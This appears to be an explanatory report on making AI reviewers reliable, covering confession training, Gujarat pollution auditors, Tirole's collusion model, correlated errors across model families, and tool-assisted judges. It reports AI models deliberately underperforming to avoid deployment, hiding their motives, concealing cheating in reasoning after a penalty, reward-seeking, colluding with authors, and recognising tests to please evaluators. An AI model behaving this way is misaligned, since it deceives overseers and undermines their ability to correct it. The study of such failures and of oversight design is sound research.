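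For its main test, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and gave it tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all responses, including those in which it did nothing wrong. The share of violations left unconfessed therefore depends on how often it broke instructions, and would be about 9% if it did so in half of its responses or 22% if it did so in a fifth.

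Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference because the model already rarely accused itself falsely. When it had misbehaved, the trained model more often stated that it had failed a specific goal, whereas before training it might have said it was unsure. The model was therefore already somewhat candid before training, and a developer could get part of the benefit just by asking for a separate report.

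Results appeared to get worse on one test, in which the model was told that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment and so had a reason to underperform. After training, the model often admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay under the limit. That admission is enough for someone looking for errors, but it omits what matters most to someone investigating the model's motives.

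Almost all the missed confessions happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise it had made a mistake, as the second premise predicts. A reward for honesty gets Ruth to mention a bug she noticed and hoped nobody would find. Imran would honestly report that his code counts 30 calendar days, but he would not flag this as a mistake because he believes the contract requires it.

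Confessions also conflict with blinding, because the model confesses in the same conversation where it did the work. Barak and colleagues consider this an advantage, since the model still has access to the internal computations behind its answer. Its confession might reveal that the answer was a guess, which a reviewer reading only the answer could not detect. They proposed comparing confessions about a model's own work with confessions about another model's, but had not yet done so. That comparison would show whether the extra access outweighs any leniency.

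Separate rewards also don't guarantee separate behaviour. *Split Personality Training* (2026) notes that confession training changes the same weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) that produce the ordinary answers, so in theory it could make those answers worse. The paper instead proposes putting the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of additional weights that is switched off while the main model works. Training the adapter then cannot affect the main model.

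OpenAI describes its work as a limited-scale proof of concept. A confession comes after the fact, so it can reveal a bad patch but not prevent one. However, the grader does not need to know the right answer, so developers could add confessions to ordinary training tasks as well as special safety tests.

### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text often reveals shortcuts that aren't visible in the answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning. The penalty reduced the model's reward for disclosing a fault, whereas confessions reward a model for doing so.

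Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that the model's use of words associated with cheating fell by 61% over the course of training, while signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of its cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

The 61% refers to words, not disclosed shortcuts, and the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end. But anyone who judged the run by the reasoning alone would have seen a large improvement while the work was getting worse.

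This small run did not contribute to any production model. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, Google found that mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the silence, though the evidence is only two runs.

The result complicates the division between the two groups of remedies for self-review. The penalty was an incentive, but it also took information away from anyone who might later review the work. A reviewer could then miss a shortcut for lack of information, even though a badly placed incentive caused that lack. Developers who started to punish models for what they confess would presumably get the same result.

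A model's reasoning can also omit its motives without any such penalty. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of o3 discussed the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A trial in India shows more directly what happens when reviewers stop depending on the people they review. In Gujarat, industrial plants with a high potential for pollution must submit a yearly audit. Each plant chooses and pays its own auditor. To prevent cheating, the rules already barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator withdraw the licence of an auditor who filed false reports. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable.

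*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial in which the researchers worked with the regulator to change the arrangement for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random.

| | Usual arrangement | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | Random assignment |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
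| Typical fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Re-checks | Very little oversight | Unannounced visits to check 20% of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | A bonus scheme in the second year |

Engineering colleges did the re-checks, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. They measured the same pollutants at the same places and never audited these plants themselves. In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings were closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

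Under the usual arrangement, 29% of the audit readings falsely showed a pollutant to be within the legal limit. Many of these were just below the limit, where they looked plausible. The trial lowered the rate of such false readings by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

The result also held when Duflo and colleagues compared the same auditors' reports across the two groups. Fifteen audit firms worked under both arrangements in the second year. They had the same skills and equipment in both, but reported more truthfully under the trial arrangement. This comparison separates distorted judgment from ignorance about as well as field evidence can.

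However, the auditors did not always know the true readings. Under the usual arrangement, an audit often cost less than the measurements it was supposed to include, so some auditors had evidently not taken them all. The trial gave auditors both the money and a reason to measure, so the new incentives produced knowledge that they had lacked.

Given this, the second premise holds only if "able to see" includes errors that a reviewer would find if it made the effort. An AI reviewer might likewise pass a patch because it never ran the available tests. Giving it someone else's patch would not reveal the cause, since it might not run the tests there either. Its failure would then look like a knowledge gap. A developer would first have to reward it for finding faults, or require it to run the tests, and then see what it still missed.

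Review can also improve the author's behavior. The plants in the trial reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they expected the regulator to receive more truthful reports. The dirtiest plants reduced it most. A count of the errors that a reviewer catches would leave out this benefit.

The trial introduced all its changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped in the second year. The higher fee alone seems unlikely to explain the results. They estimate that proper measurements cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than taking none, while the average fee rose by only 21,000.

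They also argue that the parts depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still accept money from the plant. Without random assignment, auditors known for leniency would still win business. Even with random assignment, an inadequate fee would not cover the cost of the measurements. They cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when audits were reasonably likely. If this is right, adopting only the remedy that looks most useful may achieve very little, which would be a problem for the fifth premise.

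### A supervisor who can be bought

Separating incentives addresses cases where the reviewer's reward already depends on the verdict. In collusion, the author and reviewer also agree on a favourable verdict because both gain from it. The economist Jean Tirole published the standard model of this problem in 1986. It has an owner, a worker and a supervisor. The worker knows whether the job is easy and gains if the owner believes it is hard. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof that the job is easy and otherwise learns nothing. The supervisor can hide proof but cannot invent it, so the worker may pay the supervisor to hide it.

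In Tirole's solution, the owner pays the supervisor at least as much for proof as the worker would offer to suppress it. This prevents bribery, but at the owner's expense.

The idea fits in one inequality once re-checks are added. Let *g* be what the author gains from a false approval, and *k* the fraction of that gain that the author can pass on to the reviewer. Let *r* be the reviewer's reward for reporting the fault, *p* the chance that a re-check exposes a false approval, and *F* what the reviewer then loses. Honest reporting pays at least as well as collusion when:

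*r* + *pF* ≥ *kg*

Suppose Ruth gains £100 if Imran approves a patch he knows is faulty, and she can repay him with favours worth £50. If the company re-checks one approval in five and Imran loses £150 when it catches a false one, his expected loss is £30. Colluding therefore gains him £20 on average, so a £20 reward for reporting the fault is enough to remove the advantage.

The common measures against collusion each change one of these terms:

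- Random assignment lowers *k*, because the author cannot choose a friendly reviewer and neither of them can count on meeting again.
- Restricted communication also lowers *k*, by making it harder to agree on anything.
- A reward for confirmed finds raises *r*.
- Known bad cases, mixed in with ordinary work, raise *p*, because the overseer already knows what the reviewer should report.

Reviewers should be rewarded only for confirmed finds because a real reviewer, unlike Tirole's supervisor, can invent evidence. A model rewarded for every objection would have an incentive to object to good code. The Gujarat bonus avoided a similar problem by paying auditors for agreement with the re-checks, so they had nothing to gain from exaggerating the pollution.

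Tirole's model also contains the second premise. When the supervisor has learned nothing, the worker has no reason to pay for silence, and the owner's reward produces no proof. If Imran has misread the contract, no value of *r* or *F* in the example will make him report the fault.

### How far these measures have been tested on AI reviewers

A reward shared by the author and reviewer models could bias the reviewer as a bribe would, without any deal between them. If training rewarded both models whenever a task was completed, both would have learned to favour approval. Separating their rewards would then be more useful than keeping the models apart. Leniency alone does not prove collusion, since GPT-5 overrated its own faulty patches with no partner to coordinate with.

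For most of the four measures, the evidence from AI reviewers is indirect. Random assignment has the weakest support. It worked in Gujarat alongside other measures, among firms with separate reputations and businesses to protect. Copies of one model have neither, so choosing at random between them should change very little. Random assignment would make more sense with a pool of different reviewers, perhaps from several developers.

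Developers already restrict communication. For example, Anthropic's second reviewing agent does not see the conversation that produced the code. The experiments with fresh conversations measured how this affects bias about authorship, but they did not involve two models with a reason to coordinate. The restriction also cannot be complete, because the reviewer has to read what the author wrote.

The confession experiments come closest to testing rewards for confirmed finds. The grader rewarded admissions it could check, and Barak and colleagues argue that checking one stated fault is much easier than searching for all of them. The same reasoning should apply to a reviewer that reports faults in another model's work. However, the model was reporting on itself, and its admissions did not reduce anyone's reward. A colluding reviewer loses something by reporting the truth, so the confession results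 may overstate how honestly it would report.

AI researchers already use known bad cases to measure reviewers, as in the experiments by Khullar and colleagues and by Song. Such cases deter collusion only if the reviewer expects them and loses something when it lets one through. Duflo and colleagues cite the economist David Rahman's theoretical argument for this, in which an overseer secretly changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports it. In Gujarat they could use re-checks instead, because pollution already varied unpredictably.

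Researchers in AI control, a field that plans for models working against their overseers, have tried planted faults on reviewers they had told to collude. These tests can show whether planted faults work against deliberate collusion, but not how often reviewers collude without being told to. The planted cases also have to look like ordinary work, because a reviewer that can pick them out could be strict with those and lenient with everything else. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that recognised a test of their loyalties and chose the answer they thought the evaluators wanted.

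## Using reviewers that differ

If Imran reads "30 days" as calendar days, he will approve the faulty refund code regardless of whether his name is on it or what he earns for it. Under the third premise of the matching argument, only added information can expose such an error. Another reviewer can provide that information, but only if she reads the contract differently. The method in the UT Austin lecture is to choose a reviewer from another developer, and so from another model family (models from one developer that share a design or training lineage), to try to get this difference. How well this works depends on how often models from different families make the same mistakes.

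### How often models are wrong together

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so their overall agreement is a poor measure of shared error. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked only at questions that both models got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. They used answers from 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard and 349 models on Hugging Face's leaderboard. Helm's questions have three wrong options, so models that erred at random would match a third of the time, but these models matched 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

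Models from the same company agreed on errors more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, raising one model's accuracy by one standard deviation went with 5.5 points more agreement on errors, compared with 2.2 points for sharing a company. On Hugging Face, sharing a company mattered more, at 6.6 points compared with 1.4 for accuracy. Accurate models may agree more partly because they get the easy questions right, so their errors fall on the same few questions, such as those with a very tempting wrong option.

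Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure called CAPA, short for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree if their errors were independent:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and would choose the same wrong option on another 1.3%, for an expected agreement of 65.3%. If they actually agree on 75%, CAPA is 0.097 / 0.347, or 0.28. A value of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each option, so a confident choice counts for more than a near tie. Among leading models,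 CAPA rose with capability.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models without a reference answer. Every judge gave higher scores to models that were more similar to it. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% versus 41%). The link between similarity and score weakened after the researchers adjusted for accuracy but remained significant for all nine judges.

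Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, but a knowledge gap could produce the same pattern. Kim and colleagues marked a model's answer as correct whenever it matched the judge's own answer, so the judge never saw the other model's work and could not have favoured it. This scoring still made less accurate models look better than they were, especially models from the judge's own company, because the judge and the model shared wrong answers. A reviewer similar to the model it reviews can therefore look biased when it only makes the same mistakes, and blinding would not help.

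Most of these models are now old. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested newer judges that might be expected to make different errors because their designs differ. One of them, Jev, returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text, whereas the language models reason before they answer. On the verdicts where Jev was most confidently wrong, the language models made the same error 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. However, "wrong" here means that the judge disagreed with human raters. Most of the judges were harsher than the raters, perhaps because the raters followed unwritten conventions.

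People share errors too. In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote on each output. This works well only if the versions fail on different inputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports an experiment in which students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from one specification, without discussing it with each other. Each version was run on a million test cases. Twenty-three were right more than 99.9% of the time, but the 27 versions failed together substantially more often than independent programs would have. On some inputs, eight failed at once. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts had been hardest.

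In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs that AI coding agents wrote in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, against an expected 115. Many of the faulty programs contained the same geometrical mistake. They had to check whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from different developers made this mistake, in all three languages, so presumably many "different" reviewers would have approved it. But none of the tested programs from OpenAI's agent Codex failed.

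Having three programs vote still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million tests. A single program accounted for more than half of the failures, and two sound programs could always outvote it. But the worst trio failed 419 times, apparently because its members shared a mistake. Voting therefore removed the errors that one program made alone but left most of the shared ones.

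### Calculating false agreement

When two reviewers accept the same false claim, neither objects. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) calls this false agreement and calculates its rate from three quantities. The first two, *p*₁ and *p*₂, are the shares of false claims that each reviewer accepts. The third, *ρ*, is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both reviewers accept exactly the same false claims.

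If the errors were independent, both reviewers would accept a false claim at the rate *p*₁*p*₂. The covariance of their errors is the amount by which the true rate, FA, exceeds this. A correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of an error with probability *p* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Rearranging gives:

FA = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) · *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

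Suppose a developer has two reviewers that each accept 20% of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. The developer could replace the second reviewer with one that is equally accurate but less similar to the first, or with one that is just as similar to the first but makes half as many errors.

| Second reviewer | *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *ρ* | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original | 20% | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
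| Less similar | 20% | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| More accurate | 20% | 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% |

In this example, the second reviewer's accuracy matters more than its difference from the first. Work by Kim and colleagues suggests that the more accurate reviewer may also share more of the first reviewer's errors. But the less similar reviewer would be the better choice only if the more accurate one's correlation with the first rose above 0.51.

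Gorbett and colleagues measured these quantities in 15 open models from five families. The models judged fixed claims from five datasets, including number comparisons, film reviews and common misconceptions. To compare families, the researchers used probes, small classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activations whether the model treats a claim as true. They used two kinds of probe, which separate true from false in different ways.

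| Probe | Correlation, same family | Correlation, different families | False agreement, same family | False agreement, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation with both probes, but false agreement rose slightly with the logistic probe and fell slightly with the other. Differences in accuracy explain part of this. Two of the families contained only one model each, so these models appeared only in cross-family pairs, and they were less accurate than average. Without them, false agreement with the logistic probe was 8.4% for both same-family and cross-family pairs, and with the other probe it was still lower for cross-family pairs (8.9%, against 9.8% for same-family pairs). False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer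 has much more to gain from choosing a pair with low false agreement than from insisting on two families.

The researchers also compared the probes with the models' ordinary yes-or-no answers, after adjusting for how often each produced a yes. False agreement was 13.3% for the answers and 9.1% for the mass-mean probes. Nearly all of the improvement came from the first term of the formula, which fell from 9.3% to 5.4% because the probes were more accurate, while the correlation term barely changed.

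These results apply only loosely to a model reviewing a patch. The models judged ready-made claims, not each other's work, and the researchers switched off written reasoning in the six models that supported it. Gorbett and colleagues think errors may correlate more when one model judges what another has written.

### A consistency check that needs no answer key

Calculating any of these figures requires knowing which claims are false, but Gorbett and colleagues also devised a check that doesn't. They pair each claim with an opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true, and ask both reviewers about each claim separately. In one pair, the first claim is that 61 is less than 72 and the second is that it is greater. A reviewer that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, even if nobody knows which. If both reviewers accept both, they share an error.

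If two reviewers both accept two claims that contradict each other, they have agreed on at least one false claim. The rate at which this happens is a lower bound on false agreement, which the researchers call the consistency floor. Suppose two reviewers judge 100 pairs, each containing a true claim and a false claim that contradicts it, and both accept the false claim in 10 pairs. The rate of false agreement is 10%. In 6 of those pairs, both reviewers also accept the true claim, so the check gives a floor of 6% without an answer key. It misses the other 4 because at least one reviewer rejected the true claim.

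With the models' ordinary answers, the check exposed 30% to 78% of false agreement, depending on the dataset, after the researchers corrected for a tendency to say yes. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of what two models both accepted was false, and the check alone could prove that 2% to 11% was false.

This check would not catch Imran's error. He accepts "The customer has 30 calendar days" and rejects "The customer has 30 working days", and so would a colleague who has misread the contract in the same way. Their verdicts are consistent, so without the contract nobody could distinguish them from the verdicts of two people who are right. The check is therefore best at finding reviewers who agree too readily. A low score doesn't show that a reviewer is accurate, because a model that has learned to avoid contradictions can score close to zero whatever errors it makes.

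### How much a panel adds

If one additional reviewer may share the author's errors, a developer might try a whole panel. The value of the extra votes again depends on correlation. Suppose *k* reviewers have equally variable errors, and the correlation between any two of them is *ρ*. The average of their votes varies as much as the average of this many independent votes:

*n*_eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

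Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine judges from seven families. The judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. As a panel grows, *n*_eff approaches 1/*ρ*, here about 2.6, so adding more judges of the same kind would never provide a third independent vote.

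The majority vote of the nine-judge panel was right 72.0% of the time, about as often as its best member (71.8%). On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, although nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

Kohli also kept only the best judge from each family, and the effective number of votes fell to 1.93. The three pairs with the most correlated errors all came from different developers. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable minority readings, since Kohli deliberately included sentences that people disagreed about. But even on sentences where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the panel's effective number of votes was only 2.7.

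An average correlation can also hide the worst cases. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all 15 models in one pool were wrong together on about 3% of questions, far more than their average correlation predicted. Keeping only one model per provider did not eliminate the difference. Its size is uncertain because every model was wrong on only 22 questions.

In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) had more success with a panel at Amazon. They created 21 judges by giving seven models from different families three prompts each, and asked them whether product descriptions supported claims such as "the colour is silver". The 21 judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, yet no single judge beat the panel. Three models from different families, with one prompt each, were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one family with three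 prompts. An expert rechecked 100 cases on which all 21 judges had agreed and overturned none of them.

The contrast with Kohli's 9.1% is probably due largely to the task, since it is easier to tell whether a product title mentions silver than whether one sentence implies another. The scoring also favoured the panel, because experts ruled on every label the panel disputed, but the researchers mostly accepted the original label without review when the panel agreed with it.

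### Where a different reviewer helped most

The best evidence for reviewers from other model families comes from *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), a study of 37 models on nine benchmarks, from Sudoku and school mathematics to specialist science. One model, the solver, answered a problem, and another, the verifier, judged the solution correct or incorrect. If a solver keeps trying until the verifier accepts, its final accuracy approaches the verifier's precision, the share of accepted solutions that are right. The study therefore defines verifier gain as that precision minus the solver's original accuracy.

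For example, suppose a solver is right 60% of the time, and its verifier accepts 90% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 100 solutions, the verifier accepts 54 right ones and 12 wrong ones, so its precision is 82% and the gain is 22 points. If the verifier instead accepted 60% of wrong solutions, its precision would be 69% and the gain only 9 points.

Verification helped most when the verifier came from a different model family than the solver, and least when a model checked itself. The more a verifier's own solutions resembled the solver's, the more wrong solutions it accepted. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more of their own wrong solutions but slightly fewer wrong solutions from other families. The strongest reasoning models gained very little from self-review, perhaps because they had already checked their work while solving. Qwen3 models used phrases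 such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions, compared with 1–2% for two older families.

Part of the difference in gain could arise even if verifiers judged every solver's work the same way. A strong model makes few errors, so checking its own solutions can add little accuracy. The cross-family average includes many weaker solvers, which leave more errors to catch. Comparing how often verifiers accept wrong solutions avoids this problem, but the errors still differ between solvers, and a strong model's may be harder for any verifier to spot.

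Verification also helped more with mathematics and logic than with factual recall. Anyone can check a completed Sudoku by looking for repeated digits, but someone who checks a factual claim usually has to know the fact. This fits the third premise, because a second model with the same gap in its knowledge has nothing to check the claim against.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song reused Claude's 30 pieces of work, with their 150 planted errors, and added reviewers from OpenAI and Google. One review by Claude in a fresh session and one by GPT-5.4 together matched 56.7% of the planted errors, while two fresh reviews by Claude matched 42.7%. These were among the best runs, but across all combinations of runs, every mixed pair (44.7–56.7%) matched more errors than any pair of Claude reviews (30.0–42.7%).

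GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. In the runs behind the main result, it matched 64 errors in a single review. Claude's three runs matched 56, 37 and 29, so any pair of Claude reviews included one that matched 37 or fewer. On the 29 pieces of work for which every session succeeded, the mixed pair matched 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews matched 76, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The language mismatch in Song's scoring may also have exaggerated Claude's disadvantage, since two-thirds of Claude's reviews in the first run were in English.

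Using a different reviewer did not help when that reviewer was weak. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, had an F1 of 24.0% with the original request and 27.0% without it, compared with 28.6% for Claude in a fresh session. Which reviewer did better also depended on the kind of work. Claude scored higher than GPT-5.4 on code (40.7% against 37.2%) but much lower on technical tutorials (24.5% against 42.1%). Song did not test these differences for significance.

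### Why these results can all be right

Lu and colleagues compared reviewers from other families with self-review, while Gorbett and colleagues mainly compared reviewers from other families with siblings. A model's errors presumably overlap most with those of its own copy. Suppose the correlation with a copy is 0.8 and every reviewer accepts 20% of false claims. The formula then gives false agreement of 16.8% for a copy, 9.8% for a sibling with a correlation of 0.36, and 8.2% for an outsider with a correlation of 0.26. Most of the improvement comes from replacing the copy with a sibling, and using another developer's model adds little. The 0.8 is an assumption, but any value well above 0.36 would give the same pattern.

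The studies also combine verdicts in different ways. Kohli's judges voted, so one correct judge could be outvoted by eight that shared an error. Song counted an error as found if either reviewer reported it, so a second reviewer can only add to the total, but this rule also lets in more false alarms. On average, fewer than 30% of the problems that GPT-5.4 reported matched a planted error, although some of the others may have been real, unplanted faults.

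Different reviewers also have gaps in their knowledge. Using a keyword search, Song attributed about 9% of the other models' false alarms to such gaps. In most of these, the reviewer objected that a real feature or tool did not exist. Kim and colleagues found the same problem in their judges, which underrated models more accurate than themselves.

Finally, the planted errors probably tested whether a reviewer notices a fault more than whether it has the knowledge to recognise one. Claude planted the errors itself, so it almost certainly had the knowledge to recognise at least some of them, yet its best review missed more than 60%. Reviewing again without new information also helped. No single review by Claude matched more than 56 errors, but two together matched 64. The third premise therefore needs an exception for errors that a reviewer could recognise but happens to miss on one occasion,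 because repeating the review can catch some of them.

### Ability or difference

Replacing a reviewer changes both the reviewer's ability and how its errors overlap with the author's. For the third premise, it doesn't matter which change catches the error, because either way the new reviewer contributes something the old one lacked. But it matters a great deal to a developer, because if the benefit comes from ability, a stronger model from the same developer may do as well as a rival's, and a weaker model from elsewhere may be a waste of money. Changing the model also removes any preference the reviewer had for its own work, so an improvement does not prove that the author lacked knowledge.

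To separate the effects of ability and difference, researchers would have to compare equally accurate reviewers whose errors overlap with the author's to different degrees. Gorbett and colleagues came closest when they left out the two weak families, and the advantage of a reviewer from a different family was then one percentage point or nothing. Song recommends an experiment that varies the author, the reviewer and the context separately.

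Until someone does this, ability looks like the safer basis for choosing a reviewer, provided that the reviewer isn't a copy of the author. But general accuracy and the company that made the reviewer are both indirect guides to whether it will catch the author's errors. A developer can learn more by giving candidate reviewers a set of the author's known errors and counting how many each one catches. If every candidate misses the same errors, adding more of them to a panel won't help, and someone will have to check the work directly, for example by running the code or reading the contract.

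## Checking against tools, reference answers and people

A second model draws on its own training, so it may have learned the same mistake as the author. The result of a test run depends on what the program does. If Ruth's loop returns 9 items, the test will show 9 even if every available model expects 10.

The formula for false agreement shows how much this could help. If two related models each accept 20% of faulty patches and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will accept 9.8% of faulty patches. If a developer replaces one model with a test suite that also misses 20%, but whose misses are independent of the remaining model's, only 4% get past both. If that model wrote the tests, however, they probably miss the same cases it does, and much of the advantage disappears.

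Under the third premise, closing a knowledge gap requires added information. Tools, reference answers and people can all supply it, but each leaves something unchecked.

### What a tool leaves unchecked

| Tool | What determines the result | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Test run | What the program does with the chosen inputs | Nobody tried the input that fails, or the expected output is wrong |
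| Web search | What somebody has published | The page is wrong, or the reviewer misreads it |
| Proof checker | Whether each step of a formal proof follows from the rules | The proof is valid, but of the wrong statement |

Neither tests nor a formal proof would help Imran, even though a proof can cover every possible input and a test suite covers only the inputs in it. His tests already pass. He could also prove that his code grants a refund exactly when the claim arrives within 30 calendar days, and a proof checker would rightly accept the proof. Both tools compare the code with his idea of the rule, and that idea is wrong, so he needs to check it against the contract.

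### Judges with search and code execution

Interest in tools grew partly because models had done poorly at correcting themselves unaided. Huang and colleagues (2023) found that models asked to reconsider their own reasoning without outside feedback often failed to improve it and sometimes made it worse. In the same year, Gou and colleagues presented CRITIC, in which a model checks its draft with external tools and then revises it. CRITIC improved results in question answering and programming, and reduced toxic text.

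Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave tools to judges that had to choose the better of two answers. Their system works in three steps:

1. A model reads each answer and decides which tools would help.
2. The tools run. The fact checker splits an answer into single claims and searches the web for support for each one. The code checker can write tests for a program and run them. A third tool uses code to check calculations.
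3. A model reads the results and chooses an answer.

If no tool seems useful, the system falls back on an ordinary judge. The researchers compared the system with judges that had no tools, using pairs of answers in which one was known to be better, so guessing would score 50%.

| Task | Judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
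| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Competition programming | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31% | 71% |
| Competition programming | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 38% | 72% |

On factual answers, search raised the score of the judge with a simple prompt by 18 percentage points. But a better prompt, which among other things told GPT-4o to write its own answer first, raised it by 15 points without any outside information. GPT-4o could therefore already recognise most of the errors that search seemed to expose. A developer who tested only the simple prompt, with and without search, would have concluded that the judge lacked knowledge and paid for search.

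On the programming tasks, the judges scored well below the 50% or so they would have got by guessing. The correct programs came from the benchmark and the faulty ones from GPT-4, and the judges usually chose GPT-4's. Findeis and colleagues suggest self-preference as a possible reason, though the two sets of programs also differed slightly in style. Running code raised GPT-4o's score by 34 points, but the first 12 only brought it up to the level of guessing. Outside information can evidently help correct bias as well as ignorance, as Myers thought when he told testers to write down the expected output.

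Even with code execution, the judges chose the wrong program more than a quarter of the time. The tool designed its own checks and reported only its conclusion, so it could miss the failing case or misread the output. The search tool has a similar weakness, because a model decides whether the search results support the claim.

Tools gave mixed results in mathematics. Findeis and colleagues took 116 school-level word problems that GPT-4o had answered wrongly and paired each wrong answer with the right one. Judges with the calculation tool chose the right answer only about 56% of the time, and GPT-4o with the detailed prompt and no tools did better. On another set of mathematics problems, the judges with tools did better than GPT-4o with that prompt. They may have done poorly on the word problems because many errors in such problems come from misreading the question, and running the calculation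 then confirms the arithmetic of the wrong problem.

Adding tools can also make judges less accurate. On simple programming tasks, where the GPT-4-type judges were already right more than 97% of the time, tools lowered accuracy by up to 9%, perhaps because running the code introduced errors. The researchers also examined 30 of the system's failures by hand. In 9 the system chose the wrong tool, and in 18 the judge was wrong with or without tools.

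All these judges date from 2024 or earlier. Current models write better tests and read search results more carefully, so they would presumably gain more from the same tools, but they would also start from a higher score.

### What a reference answer adds

A reference answer changes the reviewer's task from deciding what is true to deciding whether two answers match. A reviewer that has never read the contract could reject Imran's patch if given the line "30 working days". A reference answer should be the most direct remedy for a knowledge gap, if it is right and the reviewer follows it.

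Part of the benefit of a reference answer could come from having any reference at all, rather than from the knowledge it adds. An experiment in *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) helps to separate the two. Eleven judges answered questions and then marked other models' answers to the same questions as correct or incorrect. In one condition, each judge received its own earlier answer as the reference, which gave it something to compare with but no new knowledge.

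The researchers wanted to know whether judges mark better on questions they can answer. A simple comparison would mislead, because most judges approve too readily. On MMLU Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, they marked answers as correct 11 to 22 percentage points more often than the answers deserved. A lenient judge looks accurate whenever the answer is right, and answers are more often right on easy questions, which the judge can also answer. Lin and colleagues therefore used a partial correlation, which adjusts for whether the answer under review was right:

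*r*(*GJ*|*A*) = (*r*(*GJ*) − *r*(*GA*) *r*(*JA*)) / √((1 − *r*(*GA*)²)(1 − *r*(*JA*)²))

Here *G* records whether the judge's own answer was right, *J* whether its verdict was right, and *A* whether the answer under review was right. Suppose the correlation is 0.35 between *G* and *J*, 0.4 between *A* and *G*, and 0.5 between *A* and *J*. The partial correlation between *G* and *J*, controlling for *A*, is 0.15 / 0.79, or 0.19, so nearly half of the original correlation came from easy questions.

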